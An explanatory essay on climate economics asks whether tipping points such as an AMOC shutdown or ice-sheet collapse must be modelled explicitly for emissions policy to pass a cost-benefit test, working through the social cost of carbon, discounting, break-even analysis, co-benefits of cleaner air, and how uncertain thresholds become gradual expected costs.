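# Whether climate tipping points must be modelled explicitly for climate policy to be economically justified

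## What the question is and the terms needed to answer it

Greenhouse gas emissions warm the climate, and cutting them costs money. Economists judge whether a cut is worth its cost by putting a money value on the harm it prevents. Much of that harm grows fairly smoothly with temperature, as crop yields fall and heatwaves kill more people, but some of it may not. Past a certain level of warming, which climate scientists call a climate tipping point, part of the climate system may reorganise into a different state. For example, the West Antarctic ice sheet might collapse, or the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of ocean currents that carries heat northward, might shut down.

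Economists disagree about whether the case for cutting emissions depends on modelling these changes. Some think that the expected cost of warming (the sum of the possible costs, each multiplied by its probability) and the falling price of clean technology already justify policy, even if the physics of ice sheets and ocean currents stays unresolved. Others reply that leaving out abrupt losses biases the calculation, and that the policy it supports is too weak. Many Earth scientists agree with the second group. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, argue that widely used economic assessments understate the risk because they exclude tipping points, and that policymakers who rely on these assessments may be accepting far more risk than they think.

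### Costs, damages and discounting

A cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs with the money value of the harm it prevents. For climate policy, economists usually express both in dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide. The abatement cost is the cost of avoiding one tonne. If a firm pays $4,000 extra for a cleaner boiler and avoids 100 tonnes, its abatement cost is $40 a tonne. The social cost of carbon is the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne. Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021), in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, call it perhaps the key welfare measure in policy discussions, since governments can use it to set carbon prices. A policy passes the cost-benefit test if its abatement cost is below the social cost of carbon.

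Abatement costs, the costs of cutting emissions, rise as a policy gets stricter because the cheapest cuts come first. They can also fall over time as technology improves. A technology tipping point occurs when a clean technology becomes cheap or attractive enough for its spread to sustain itself. It affects abatement costs and is separate from climate tipping points, which involve physical systems such as ice and oceans.

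"Present value" needs explaining, because a tonne emitted today goes on doing damage for centuries. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits. At 2 per cent, $1,000 of damage a hundred years from now counts as about $138 today; at 5 per cent it counts as about $8. Li, Crépin and Lindahl (2024), in *The Economics of Tipping Points*, write the general formula as

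V = ∫ B(q(t), x(t)) · e^(−ρt) dt,

where q is what people control (a release of pollution, say), x is the stock that builds up as a result, B is the net benefit at time t, and ρ is the discount rate. The integral runs from today into the indefinite future. The factor e^(−ρt) shrinks as t grows, so the date of a loss can matter as much as its size. This will come up repeatedly, since some tipping points would do most of their damage many centuries from now.

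A one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 has an expected cost of $100. Someone who would pay $130 to remove that chance is risk averse. Risk aversion is the degree to which a decision maker will pay more than the expected cost to avoid an uncertain loss. Both ideas assume that the loss has a meaningful probability. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can give agreed probabilities to the possible outcomes, and Abrams and colleagues place climate tipping points in that category.

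### From emissions to welfare

Economists cannot observe the social cost of carbon directly, so they calculate it with an integrated assessment model. The model combines the economy, emissions, warming and damage in one four-step calculation.

A climate-economy model starts with emissions, which depend on assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. Equations for the carbon cycle and the climate then convert emissions into greenhouse gas concentrations, and concentrations into warming. A formula called the damage function converts warming into economic loss. If losses grow with the square of warming and 2°C costs 2 per cent of world output, then 3°C costs 4.5 per cent and 4°C costs 8 per cent. Losses rise faster as warming increases, but they don't jump at any temperature. Finally, the modeller subtracts the losses from what people would otherwise have consumed, converts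 consumption into welfare, and discounts and adds up the result. This step also reflects risk aversion, through the weight given to outcomes in which people end up poor.

To calculate the social cost of carbon, the modeller runs the whole chain twice, the second time with a little more carbon dioxide emitted in one year. The modeller then converts the difference in welfare between the two runs into today's dollars and divides it by the extra tonnes.

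### What makes a threshold a tipping point

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a tipping point as "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes ...". The word "often" means that a reorganisation can be slow or reversible and still meet this definition.

Scientists who met in Paris in November 2025 to prepare for the IPCC's next assessment found the definition vague, according to *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (Hansen, van der Wel and colleagues, 2026). They noted that some systems have several thresholds, and that irreversibility is clearer when a timescale is specified. They proposed defining the tipping system instead, as a component of the Earth system that undergoes self-reinforcing changes once it crosses a critical threshold, where those changes are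 abrupt, not reversible on human timescales, or both. Their proposal is not the IPCC's position.

Global Tipping Points (2023), a research collaboration, calls a change abrupt if it is rapid relative to its driver, self-perpetuating if it would continue without the driver until the system reaches a new state, and irreversible if it is difficult or impossible to undo. A change can have some of these properties without the others. Economists also distinguish changes that are difficult to undo from those that are permanent. Li and colleagues use "hysteresis" when the old state can return, but only if the pressure falls well below the level at which the system tipped, and keep "irreversibility" for permanent shifts.

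The Greenland ice sheet shows why the distinctions matter. As the ice melts, its surface sinks to lower, warmer altitudes, where it melts faster. Once the surface falls below a critical height, this feedback continues until the ice sheet collapses, even if global warming stops or reverses, so the loss is self-amplifying. It is also irreversible in practice. Abrams and colleagues cite a modelling study in which the ice sheet took tens of thousands of years to regrow fully after a partial melt, with greenhouse gases below their pre-industrial level. But the collapse would take between 1,000 and 10,000 years. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025), which favours more specific language over the term, makes the same point about ice sheets in general. It adds that the loss of Arctic summer sea ice appears to be neither irreversible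 nor self-amplifying. The summer ice is disappearing within decades, but its area declines in proportion to the forcing.

In *High Impact events and tipping dynamics*, draft slides for a forthcoming World Climate Research Programme review, Hegerl, Liddy and colleagues define tipping systems permissively. A system must have a plausible path to severe consequences and show "some or all" of the three properties. They also list latency as a common trait, meaning the delay between when a change becomes unavoidable and when it is complete. Latency matters for cost-benefit analysis because today's emissions might make the loss of an ice sheet unavoidable this century, while the resulting floods are discounted from the later date when they occur.

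Whether a system tips can depend on how fast the world warms and on random shocks, not only on temperature. Abrams and colleagues note that the AMOC appears sensitive to the rate of warming as well as the amount, so rapid warming might shut it down before the world reaches the critical temperature. A marine heatwave can push a stressed coral reef past recovery even where the reef might have survived the average climate.

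### The main candidates

There is no settled list of tipping systems, partly because definitions differ. The table follows the assessment by Abrams and colleagues, the most recent to rate each system separately, except for the Amazon timescale. That timescale is an assumption rather than a forecast, and Dietz and colleagues took it from an earlier economic model.

| System | What would change | How fast, once past the threshold | Confidence that it can tip |
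|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | Loss of the ice; about 7 m of sea-level rise | 1,000 to 10,000 years | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Collapse of ice that rests below sea level; 3 to 5 m of sea-level rise | Centuries or longer | High |
| East Antarctic ice above sea level | Up to about 34 m of sea-level rise | Perhaps several millennia | Medium |
| Permafrost | Thaw of frozen soils; release of carbon dioxide and methane | Emissions over centuries to millennia | Medium, region by region |
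| AMOC | 3 to 5°C of cooling in northern Europe; tropical rains shift south | Decades to centuries | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | Dieback; loss of stored carbon and changes in regional rainfall | About 50 years, by assumption | High locally, medium regionally, low for the whole forest |
| Warm-water coral reefs | Widespread bleaching and death of reefs | Years, if a marine heatwave sets it off | High |
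| West African monsoon | Sudden collapse or strengthening of seasonal rains | Possibly very fast | Low |

The last column rates the evidence that a system can tip under plausible future conditions, so a high rating does not mean that the system will probably tip. Judging how likely it is to tip requires knowing its threshold, and the estimated ranges are wide. Abrams and colleagues put Greenland's threshold between 0.8 and 3.4°C of global warming above the pre-industrial level. Their central estimate for coral reefs is 1.2°C, which the world has already passed. Inland East Antarctica would probably need more than 6°C to tip.

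Some researchers also sort systems by the warming level at which they might tip. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* puts the likely thresholds of land permafrost and the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets at around 1.5°C, and that of the AMOC at around 2°C. According to a newer review, described in Scientific Frontline's *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks* (2026), the world could reach up to eight tipping points below 2°C. These figures are less certain than they look. In *Insights from Climate Tipping Point Science*, a summary of the Paris workshop, Stocker, Belcher and colleagues (2026) report that scientists have not agreed on the warming levels or time frames at which these systems might tip, or on whether one would set off another.

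### What counts as modelling a tipping point

Economists can mean different things when they say that a model "includes" or omits tipping points. In the simplest case of omission, the damage function covers ordinary warming and the AMOC appears nowhere in the equations. The analyst may still discuss the AMOC in the accompanying text. Dietz and colleagues observe that tipping points have typically reached policy advice this way, as caveats to an estimate that excludes them.

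An analyst can instead add an allowance for abrupt changes that nobody has modelled. For example, raising all damages by a quarter would increase the loss at 2°C in the damage function above from 2 to 2.5 per cent of output, which would raise the social cost of carbon. But the model would still contain no ice sheet or ocean current, so nobody could use it to estimate the cost of an AMOC shutdown in particular.

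Explicit modelling gives a tipping point its own equations or its own probability of occurring. The equations are nearly always a reduced form, a simple formula that reproduces the result of a process without representing the process itself. An economist might make the yearly melt of Greenland depend on temperature and the remaining ice, and leave out the flow of individual glaciers. Modellers usually express the probability as a hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A constant hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year adds up to a chance of about 10 per cent over fifty years, but in most such models the rate rises with warming. The damage can be gradual even when the event has a definite start. In the models that Dietz and colleagues reviewed, the West Antarctic ice sheet begins to collapse at a single moment and the sea then rises slowly.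 Their own model uses both equations and probabilities. It combines eight tipping points, which together raise the social cost of carbon by about a quarter in the main version.

The claim that tipping points must be taken into account is therefore separate from the claim that they must be modelled explicitly. Someone could accept the need for an allowance for them and still think the science is too weak to support anything more detailed.

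### "Worth doing" and "strict enough"

The word "justified" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a policy's benefits exceed its costs, or it can mean the policy meets a much harder standard, that neither a stricter nor a looser version would leave people better off.

In an invented example, a country can cut its emissions in three steps of 100 million tonnes each, at abatement costs of $20, $50 and $80 a tonne. The social cost of carbon is $60 a tonne without tipping points and $90 with them. A policy of taking the first two steps costs $7 billion and prevents $12 billion of damage at the lower figure or $18 billion at the higher one, so it is worth adopting whether or not the estimate includes tipping points.

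At $60 a tonne, the country should stop after the second step, because the third costs $80 a tonne. At $90 it should take the third step too, and a government that used the lower figure would have chosen a policy that was worthwhile but too weak. The two tests can also disagree when a policy is too strict. At $60, the full three-step policy goes further than the best one but still yields a net gain, with $18 billion of benefits for $15 billion of costs.

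The example's result depends on its numbers. If the social cost of carbon without tipping points had been $30, the two-step policy would have prevented only $6 billion of damage at a cost of $7 billion. Leaving out tipping points would then have changed the conclusion about whether to act as well as how far to go.

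## How a policy can pass the cost-benefit test with tipping points left out

The two-step policy in the example above was worth adopting at $60 a tonne because the ordinary damage it prevented already exceeded its cost. Economists who want to act while the physics is unresolved use the same reasoning. How widely it applies depends on the policy's cost and on how well they can measure ordinary damage.

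### The argument as an inequality

Let D be the ordinary damage that a policy avoids, T the tipping damage it avoids, and C its cost, all as expected present values. The net benefit is

N = D + T − C.

A policy can pass the cost-benefit test without an estimate for tipping points if it meets two conditions. The damage it avoids, leaving tipping points out, must be worth more than the policy costs, and counting tipping points must not lower that benefit. If a policy meets the second condition, costs $100 million and avoids $130 million of damage before tipping points are counted, its net benefit is at least $30 million. Counting tipping points here means including all their effects on the benefit, such as any way in which a collapse would make ordinary damage worse.

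The argument needs both premises. If D is $80 million, N equals T minus $20 million, and nobody can tell whether the policy is worthwhile without knowing whether T exceeds $20 million. If D is $110 million but T is minus $15 million, the policy loses $5 million even though it passes the test on ordinary damage alone. T could be negative if the policy prevented a change that would have offset some of the warming, as a weaker AMOC does in some models. One such change wouldn't necessarily make T negative, because T is the total over all the tipping points. A policy that passes by a wide margin on ordinary damage can also remain worthwhile when T is negative. In the $130 million case, T would have to fall below minus $30 million before the policy lost money.

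Nothing here implies that T is small, so a policy that passes may still be too weak.

### Break-even analysis

When D falls short of C, an analyst can still ask how large T would have to be. Break-even analysis finds the value of an unknown quantity at which a decision changes, and then considers whether the true value is likely to be higher or lower. The unknown here is the percentage by which tipping points would raise the social cost of carbon. If s is the social cost of carbon without them and c is the abatement cost of a measure, the measure breaks even when tipping points add

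m = c/s − 1.

Suppose the social cost of carbon is $100 a tonne with tipping points left out, and three measures cut emissions at $60, $115 and $200 a tonne. The $60 measure passes the cost-benefit test, and would fail only if including tipping points lowered the social cost of carbon by more than 40 per cent. The $115 measure passes only if including them raises it by at least 15 per cent. The $200 measure passes only if including them raises it by at least 100 per cent, so the tipping damage from an extra tonne would have to be at least as large as all its other damage.

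This is easier than estimating the value of tipping points from scratch. Two analysts who disagree about whether tipping points add 20 or 60 per cent to the social cost of carbon can still agree that the $115 measure passes and the $200 measure fails. Dietz and colleagues found an increase of about a quarter, which would raise the social cost of carbon to $125 and justify the $115 measure. Half that increase would not justify it, and the $200 measure would need an increase four times as large.

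The argument is therefore strong for cheap measures, but it can't settle whether the most expensive ones are justified. The $200 measure fails the test at $100 but might still be worthwhile, since T might be large. Its supporters need a separate case, which could come from a model with tipping points or from some other way of weighing the risk.

Analysts also have to test each measure separately, because a package can pass as a whole even though its most expensive part costs more than the damage it prevents, as in the earlier example of the three-step policy.

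### Strict policies that pass on ordinary damage

Cheap measures pass the test most easily, but two studies from 2020 found that even the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C could pass, or come close, with tipping points left out. Both modified DICE, an integrated assessment model built by the economist William Nordhaus that calculates the emissions path with the highest discounted welfare. In Nordhaus's own 2016 version, that path leads to about 3.5°C of warming in 2100.

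Glanemann, Willner and Levermann (2020), in *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*, replaced the damage function. They started from work by Burke and colleagues, who compared temperature and economic growth across countries between 1960 and 2010. In that work, temperature contributes

h(T) = 0.0127T − 0.0005T²

to a country's yearly growth rate, where T here is its average temperature in degrees Celsius. Growth peaks at about 13°C. With these rounded coefficients, warming from 15 to 17°C lowers yearly growth by about 0.7 percentage points, while warming from 8 to 10°C raises it by about the same amount. DICE cannot use this formula directly, because the model has to remain free to choose how much the economy invests. Glanemann and colleagues therefore searched for a damage function that would reproduce the estimated growth losses once investment had responded.

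With the new damage function, the best path limited warming to 2°C, assuming a climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of 2.9°C. At a sensitivity of 4°C, the best target was 2.4°C. When the historical data were resampled 1,000 times, the median best target at the central sensitivity was 2.1°C, with a likely range of 1.8 to 3°C. The best target stayed at around 2°C or lower under a wide range of discounting assumptions.

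The shape of the abatement cost curve explains much of this stability. Without large-scale removal of carbon dioxide from the air, which the model excludes for this century, costs climb towards infinity as the target approaches the warming that has already happened. Once damages are high enough, raising them further hardly moves the optimum. *Climate costs smallest if warming is limited to 2°C*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, mentions that critical elements of the Earth system could shift the result towards more urgent action. The direction is probably right, but the cost curve suggests that the shift would be small in this model.

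In *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020) kept the standard quadratic damage function but updated the size of the damages and other parts of the DICE model. Better equations for the carbon cycle and the climate lowered the economically optimal warming in 2100 from 3.5°C to just below 3°C. Using a newer survey of damage estimates, which put the loss at 3°C of warming at 6.7 per cent of world output instead of 2.1 per cent, lowered it further, to 2.2°C. According to Hänsel and colleagues, Nordhaus agreed that this damage function lowers the optimum by around 1°C.

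The paper then runs the model with the discounting views of 173 experts. With all the updates included, the best path keeps warming below 2°C in 2100 under 76 per cent of those views, and below 1.5°C under 32 per cent. Nordhaus's own discounting gives 2.0°C. The paper lists tipping points among the factors it ignores, and says that including them should typically strengthen the case for action.

Some of the updates favour low targets. One set emissions of greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide to a low path, taken from another model that reaches a strict climate target. Because that path is an input, the calculation leaves out the cost of following it. Without this update, the optimal warming under Nordhaus's discounting was 2.2°C. Another update allowed carbon removal to push net emissions below zero from mid-century, but this made little difference to the temperature.

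A finding that 2°C is optimal is stronger than the inequality requires, because it means that even the last and most expensive emissions cut on the path costs no more than the ordinary damage it prevents. A weaker policy that makes the cheapest cuts first must therefore also pass. But both optimal paths begin in 2020, and delay since then has made the same targets harder to reach, while cheaper clean technology has made them easier to reach.

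### Cleaner air

Burning less coal, oil and gas also reduces air pollution. If A is the value of the resulting improvement in health, the net benefit becomes

N = D + A + T − C.

If each tonne avoided also prevents $20 of illness, the $115 measure now passes at a social cost of carbon of $100, without any allowance for tipping points. The $200 measure passes if tipping points raise that social cost by 80 per cent, instead of 100. Unlike most climate benefits, better health arrives within a few years and mostly near the source of the pollution. Discounting therefore barely reduces its value, and the country that pays for the policy receives much of the gain.

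Standard figures for the cost of climate policy usually leave out its benefits. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (August 2026), a fact sheet for journalists, gives the IPCC's estimate that limiting warming to 2°C would lower world output in 2050 by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent compared with a world without further climate policy. The estimate excludes both the climate damage avoided and the benefits of cleaner air.

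Cleaner air could be a large benefit of climate policy. *The Stern Review*, Stern's October 2026 article looking back on the British government report of that name, cites the World Health Organization's figure of seven million premature deaths a year from air pollution, but that figure includes pollution that climate policy would not prevent. For Germany, *Zwei Jahrzehnte Klimakostenforschung* (Kemfert, 2025) puts the yearly savings from renewable energy at €26 billion to €37 billion. Of this, €18 billion to €25 billion comes from lower fuel imports and belongs on the cost side of the calculation, while only the health savings belong in A.

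The value of A also depends on the policy measure. Closing a coal plant beside a city does more for health than capturing carbon dioxide at a remote cement works. If filters could clean the air more cheaply than closing the plant, A should include only the pollution that the filters would not have removed.

### How well do economists know ordinary damage?

Although we have treated D as known so far, economists disagree about it by more than the quarter that tipping points added in the model by Dietz and colleagues.

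Much of the disagreement concerns whether warming lowers the level of output or its growth rate. Suppose an economy would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year. If warming lowers output by 2 per cent once, the economy stays 2 per cent smaller than it would have been. If warming instead takes 0.2 percentage points off growth each year, the loss passes 2 per cent after a little over ten years and reaches about 15 per cent after eighty. Science Media Center Germany says the question is unresolved and that newer studies often assume the effects on growth fade with time. Permanent effects would support the damage estimates that Glanemann and colleagues used, but those estimates would be too high if the effects fade.

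The fact sheet also reports a 2025 survey by Howard and Sterner, in which 3°C of warming lowers output by 3.2 per cent if it affects only the level of output, and by 9.2 per cent if it also affects growth. Both figures exclude "climate catastrophes", a loose category that often means tipping points. The 2023 version of DICE has an ordinary loss of only 1.6 per cent at 3°C. It adds 1 percentage point for tipping points, taken from Dietz and colleagues, and half a point for other missing damages. To show that a policy passes without tipping points, an analyst must therefore use the 1.6 per cent figure rather than the 3.1 per cent total.

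Hänsel and colleagues used a 6.7 per cent loss, which falls between the two Howard and Sterner figures. The social cost of carbon rises roughly in proportion to the size of a quadratic damage function, so one of Hänsel and colleagues' central estimates, $101 a tonne, can be crudely adjusted for a different loss. With a 3.2 per cent loss, it would fall to about $50, and the $60 measure would no longer pass on ordinary damage. With a 9.2 per cent loss, it would rise to about $140, and the $115 measure would pass comfortably.

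#### Two very high estimates

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, obtained much higher figures by using the average temperature of the whole planet. Earlier studies compared a country's output with its own temperature, which correlates less strongly with extreme events. In the version published in 2026, according to the fact sheet, each degree of warming lowers world output by 26 per cent, against 3 per cent when the analysis uses local temperature. Their estimate of the social cost of carbon exceeds $1,200 a tonne. At that value, the benefit of the $200 measure is more than six times its cost, and all three measures are worthwhile whether or not tipping points are counted.

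There are reasons not to rest the argument on this result. An earlier version of *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* estimated the loss at 12 per cent per degree, less than half the later figure, and the social cost of carbon at $1,367. Global temperature also gives only one observation a year, however many countries are in the data. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research centre at a French business school, values the paper as a test of whether local studies miss shocks that hit many countries at once, but regards the loss of detail about differences between places as the method's main limitation. The result is good evidence that the standard figures might be too low, but much weaker evidence for $1,200 in particular.

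Another prominent estimate is no longer reliable. In April 2024 Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, of the Potsdam institute, published a paper in *Nature* that predicted climate damages of $38 trillion a year by 2049. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that follows withdrawn research, describes two critiques. One group of researchers noticed that the paper's projected loss of 62 per cent of world output by 2100 was about three times as large as similar earlier estimates. They traced the difference to faulty data for Uzbekistan, and when they removed that country the result was similar to the earlier estimates. Christof Schötz argued that the paper understated its uncertainty so much that its results were not statistically significant once this was corrected.

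The authors retracted the paper in December 2025. According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the corrections were too extensive for an erratum, and the authors planned to submit a new version. Their revised analysis lowered the estimated income loss after 26 years from 19 to 17 per cent and widened the uncertainty, but still found that damages by mid-century exceed the cost of cutting emissions. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved the objection. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* explains that a network of central banks and financial supervisors had used the original paper to update its climate scenarios.

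The retraction removes one piece of evidence for a high D, but it doesn't show that D is low, since the corrected figure for 2100 was close to earlier estimates.

#### What surveys of the estimates add

Combining many studies gives very different values for D depending on whether one uses the median or the mean. In *Conceptual winsorizing*, Tol (2025) collected 14,152 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 446 papers. Tol reports them per tonne of carbon. Dividing by 3.67 to convert to carbon dioxide gives a median of about $35 per tonne and a mean of about $660. The mean is so much higher because a few enormous estimates dominate it.

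Tol caps the outliers. One cap limits each country's figure to what it could pay if it spent its entire income on climate policy, which reduces the mean to about $102. A stricter cap prevents a carbon tax from raising more than all existing taxes combined, which reduces the mean to about $60. The median is $35 with or without the caps. The $60 measure passes easily under the looser cap and roughly breaks even under the stricter one. It fails if the median is used, unless tipping points add about 70 per cent to that figure.

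Tol argues for using the mean, which is consistent with a test based on expected costs. But an average across published papers isn't the expected cost across possible futures, because authors often reuse each other's models and publishing an extreme assumption doesn't make it probable. The fact sheet also advises against treating the spread between studies as a single range of uncertainty.

These surveys can also fail to separate D from T. The fact sheet summarises one by Moore and colleagues, who found a median of $39 and a mean of $132 among 1,823 estimates. The higher estimates more often included tipping points, so the mean partly reflects the damage that the argument is meant to exclude. When Moore and colleagues reweighted the literature towards features that climate economists favoured, including tipping points, the mean rose to $283.

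#### The discount rate

D is a present value, so it depends on the discount rate even if future damage is known perfectly. In an example from the fact sheet, a heatwave in ten years does €100 million of damage, and sea-level rise in 172 years does €500 million. The present value of this damage is €181 million at a discount rate of 1 per cent and €98.6 million at 2 per cent, and almost all of the difference comes from the sea-level rise. A policy that prevented both for €150 million would pass the cost-benefit test at 1 per cent but fail it at 2 per cent.

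Hänsel and colleagues set the rate with a standard formula,

r = δ + ηg,

where δ is the rate at which society marks down future wellbeing simply because it is in the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. Nordhaus uses 1.5 per cent for δ and 1.45 for η. The median answers in the expert survey were 0.5 per cent and 1. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, Nordhaus's values give a discount rate of 4.4 per cent and the median answers give 2.5 per cent.

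The table applies break-even analysis to the values that Hänsel and colleagues report for a tonne emitted in 2020. The last three columns show how much tipping points would have to add to these values for each measure to pass the cost-benefit test.

| Model and discounting | Social cost of carbon | $60 measure | $115 measure | $200 measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated DICE, bottom of the central 95 per cent of expert views | $17 | 253% | 576% | 1,076% |
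| Original DICE, Nordhaus's values | $39 | 54% | 195% | 413% |
| Updated DICE, Nordhaus's values | $82 | Passes | 40% | 144% |
| Updated DICE, median result across the experts | $101 | Passes | 14% | 98% |
| Updated DICE, median answers for δ and η | $208 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Replacing Nordhaus's values with the median answers multiplies the social cost of carbon by about 2.5, a much larger increase than the quarter added for tipping points. The discount rate also affects the value placed on tipping points, especially slow ones such as the loss of an ice sheet, so a fixed percentage would not suit every row.

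Ordinary damage exceeds the cost of the $60 measure in three of the five rows. Someone who accepts the original DICE would need tipping points, cleaner air or some other benefit to justify the measure. A measure costing $30 a tonne would pass in every row except the lowest. Cuts that cheap are still relevant to policy. Hänsel and colleagues observed in 2020 that most sectors, even in the most ambitious regions, faced carbon prices well below those implied by most of the expert views.

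## How an uncertain threshold becomes a gradual expected cost

A smooth damage function can represent the expected cost of a collapse of the AMOC, an ocean current, because nobody knows the temperature at which it would shut down. If everyone knew that the threshold was exactly 3°C, warming from 2 to 2.9°C would add nothing to that cost, and the next tenth of a degree would add all of it. With the threshold unknown, the expected cost rises gradually as warming makes a collapse more likely.

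### From a cliff to a slope

Suppose a loss L follows once warming passes a threshold, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between a and b. At a warming level W inside that range, the probability that the world has already passed the threshold is the share of the range that lies below W:

P(W) = (W − a)/(b − a).

The expected loss is L times this probability, so each extra degree of warming adds

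L/(b − a).

The last expression no longer contains W. Every degree between a and b adds the same expected loss, wherever the threshold turns out to be.

Suppose L is 10 per cent of world output, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. If the threshold lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, each degree of warming within that range adds about 3.3 percentage points of expected loss. Kopp and colleagues cite a review that put the AMOC's threshold anywhere between 1.4 and 8.0°C, with low confidence. Over that range, each degree adds about 1.5 points. If scientists narrowed the range to between 1.9 and 2.1°C, the rate would be 50 points per degree, and expected loss would rise by the full 10 points within 0.2°C of warming.

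These slopes are large compared with ordinary damage. In the damage function used earlier, where 2°C costs 2 per cent of output and 3°C costs 4.5 per cent, losses at 3°C are rising by 3 points per degree. The AMOC range would add another 1.5 points. An economist could include this in a model as one more term in the damage function, without any equations for the ocean. The term would need a value for L and a range for the threshold, but not the threshold's exact location. A model that omits the AMOC gives it a slope of zero, which would be right only if a shutdown cost nothing or could not happen at the warming levels in question.

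The straight line comes from assuming that all threshold locations are equally likely. More generally, the slope at any temperature is L times the probability density there. If the density peaked at 3°C and fell linearly to zero at 1.5 and 4.5°C, the slope would rise to 6.7 points per degree at 3°C and then decline. Expected loss would still rise gradually, but the best policy would depend on the shape of the curve.

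The range also narrows as the world warms without the system tipping. If it has not tipped by 2.5°C, the threshold must lie between 2.5 and 4.5°C, and the slope rises from 3.3 to 5 points per degree. Economic models with a hazard rate build in this updating. It works only if a collapse is visible soon after the system crosses its threshold. Börner and Dijkstra point out in *To tip or not to tip* (2026) that tipping can come long after the crossing, so an AMOC that is still flowing at 2.5°C is weak evidence that its threshold lies higher.

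### The case against steering by thresholds

Kopp and colleagues, who call for more specific language than "tipping point", also argue that thresholds this uncertain are of little use for setting targets. If sustained warming above exactly 1.50°C were known to commit the world to losing its ice sheets and coral reefs, that might justify a great effort to stop at 1.49°C. But a 2022 review with 1.5°C in its title found nothing physically special about that number. It concluded that the world may already have passed the thresholds of five systems, and that the chance of passing these and others keeps growing with warming.

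On this view, the Paris Agreement's 1.5 and 2°C goals are policy benchmarks that governments negotiated to limit cumulative harm. Interviews and surveys from 2017 suggest that many participants in the climate negotiations mistook them for physical thresholds. Kopp and colleagues worry that if warming passes 1.5°C with no visible catastrophe, some people may stop believing climate scientists and others may decide that it is too late to act. Elisabeth Gilmore, a co-author, said in a Rutgers University news release that "1.45°C is bad, and 1.55°C is worse". The derivation above supports a version of that claim for tipping damage, since every tenth of a degree inside the range adds to the expected loss.

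In at least some climate models, the AMOC collapses in some runs and survives in others, although greenhouse gas concentrations follow the same path in every run. If the real ocean behaves like this, the AMOC has no single threshold, but the expected cost of warming can still be calculated. Suppose a collapse would cost 10 per cent of output, and the AMOC collapses in 20 of 100 runs at 2.5°C and in 40 of 100 at 3.5°C. The extra degree adds 20 percentage points to the probability of collapse, and so 2 per cent of output to the expected loss. The calculation is the same whether the probability reflects ignorance or chance. More research can narrow the range for a fixed threshold, but it cannot remove chance.

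Robert Kopp also argued from ordinary damage, though without a calculation. He told Rutgers University that the obvious loss of life and property is enough to justify much more aggressive action.

### How tipping-point researchers reply

Tim Lenton, whose 2008 paper did much to establish the subject, told the environmental news site Grist that Kopp's paper misrepresented efforts to clarify the term and could give readers the false impression that tipping points don't exist. But the paper calls many of the phenomena important and well worth studying, so its criticism is mainly of the label and how people use it. Lenton also said that in his experience the idea helps people understand the risks. There is little evidence on whether it does. In one experiment described by Kopp and colleagues, people who read about tipping points and people who read about steady change ended up with similar beliefs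 about whether society could control the problem.

Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), with Lenton among them, answer the charge of vagueness more fully in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*. They concede that people often use "tipping point" loosely, and reserve it for changes with self-reinforcing feedbacks, a threshold and persistence. They also say that most thresholds are surfaces rather than points. The Amazon's stability depends on at least temperature, rainfall, dry-season intensity and deforestation, so the critical temperature can move as people clear the forest. This is a good defence of the concept, but it makes a single temperature even less suitable as a target.

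Milkoreit and Willcock (2025) give the main reply on policy in *Governance of Earth system tipping points*, a section of the *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*. They argue that uncertainty about thresholds strengthens the case for precaution, because the changes could be severe and irreversible. The arithmetic partly supports this even without irreversibility. Compare a threshold between 1.5 and 4.5°C with one between 2.9 and 3.1°C, both ranges centred on 3°C. At 2°C of warming, the wide range gives an expected loss of 1.7 per cent of output and the narrow one gives none. At 4°C, the wide range gives 8.3 per cent and the narrow one the full 10 per cent. More uncertainty therefore raises the expected loss only while warming is below the middle of the range. But even at 4°C, the wide range gives a reason to limit further warming, since the threshold might still lie ahead, whereas under the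 narrow range the full loss has already occurred.

Milkoreit and Willcock agree with Kopp and colleagues that every additional 0.1°C increases the risk, but the two groups disagree about whether tipping points need institutions of their own. Milkoreit and Willcock think that speeding up existing climate policy will not be enough. Kopp and colleagues would treat tipping as one element of ordinary risk management, and they would test any call for more by asking what actions someone would take if, and only if, they knew that a tipping point was close.

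### Decisions that do depend on the physics

Some decisions pass that test, most clearly when the threshold is near and its location is known to within a narrow range. If the threshold lies between 1.9 and 2.1°C and crossing it would reduce output by 10 per cent, holding warming at 1.9 instead of 2.1°C avoids the whole loss, while holding it at 2.3 instead of 2.5°C avoids none of it. A government using the wider range of 1.5 to 4.5°C would value each policy at about 0.7 per cent of output, and could badly misjudge both.

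The slope formula assumes warming reaches a level and stays there. Many plans now assume warming will temporarily overshoot 1.5°C, then fall as people remove carbon dioxide from the air. In *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) combined published estimates of each system's threshold and tipping speed with a simple model of tipping. A slow system can avoid tipping if its time above the threshold is short compared with the time it takes to tip.

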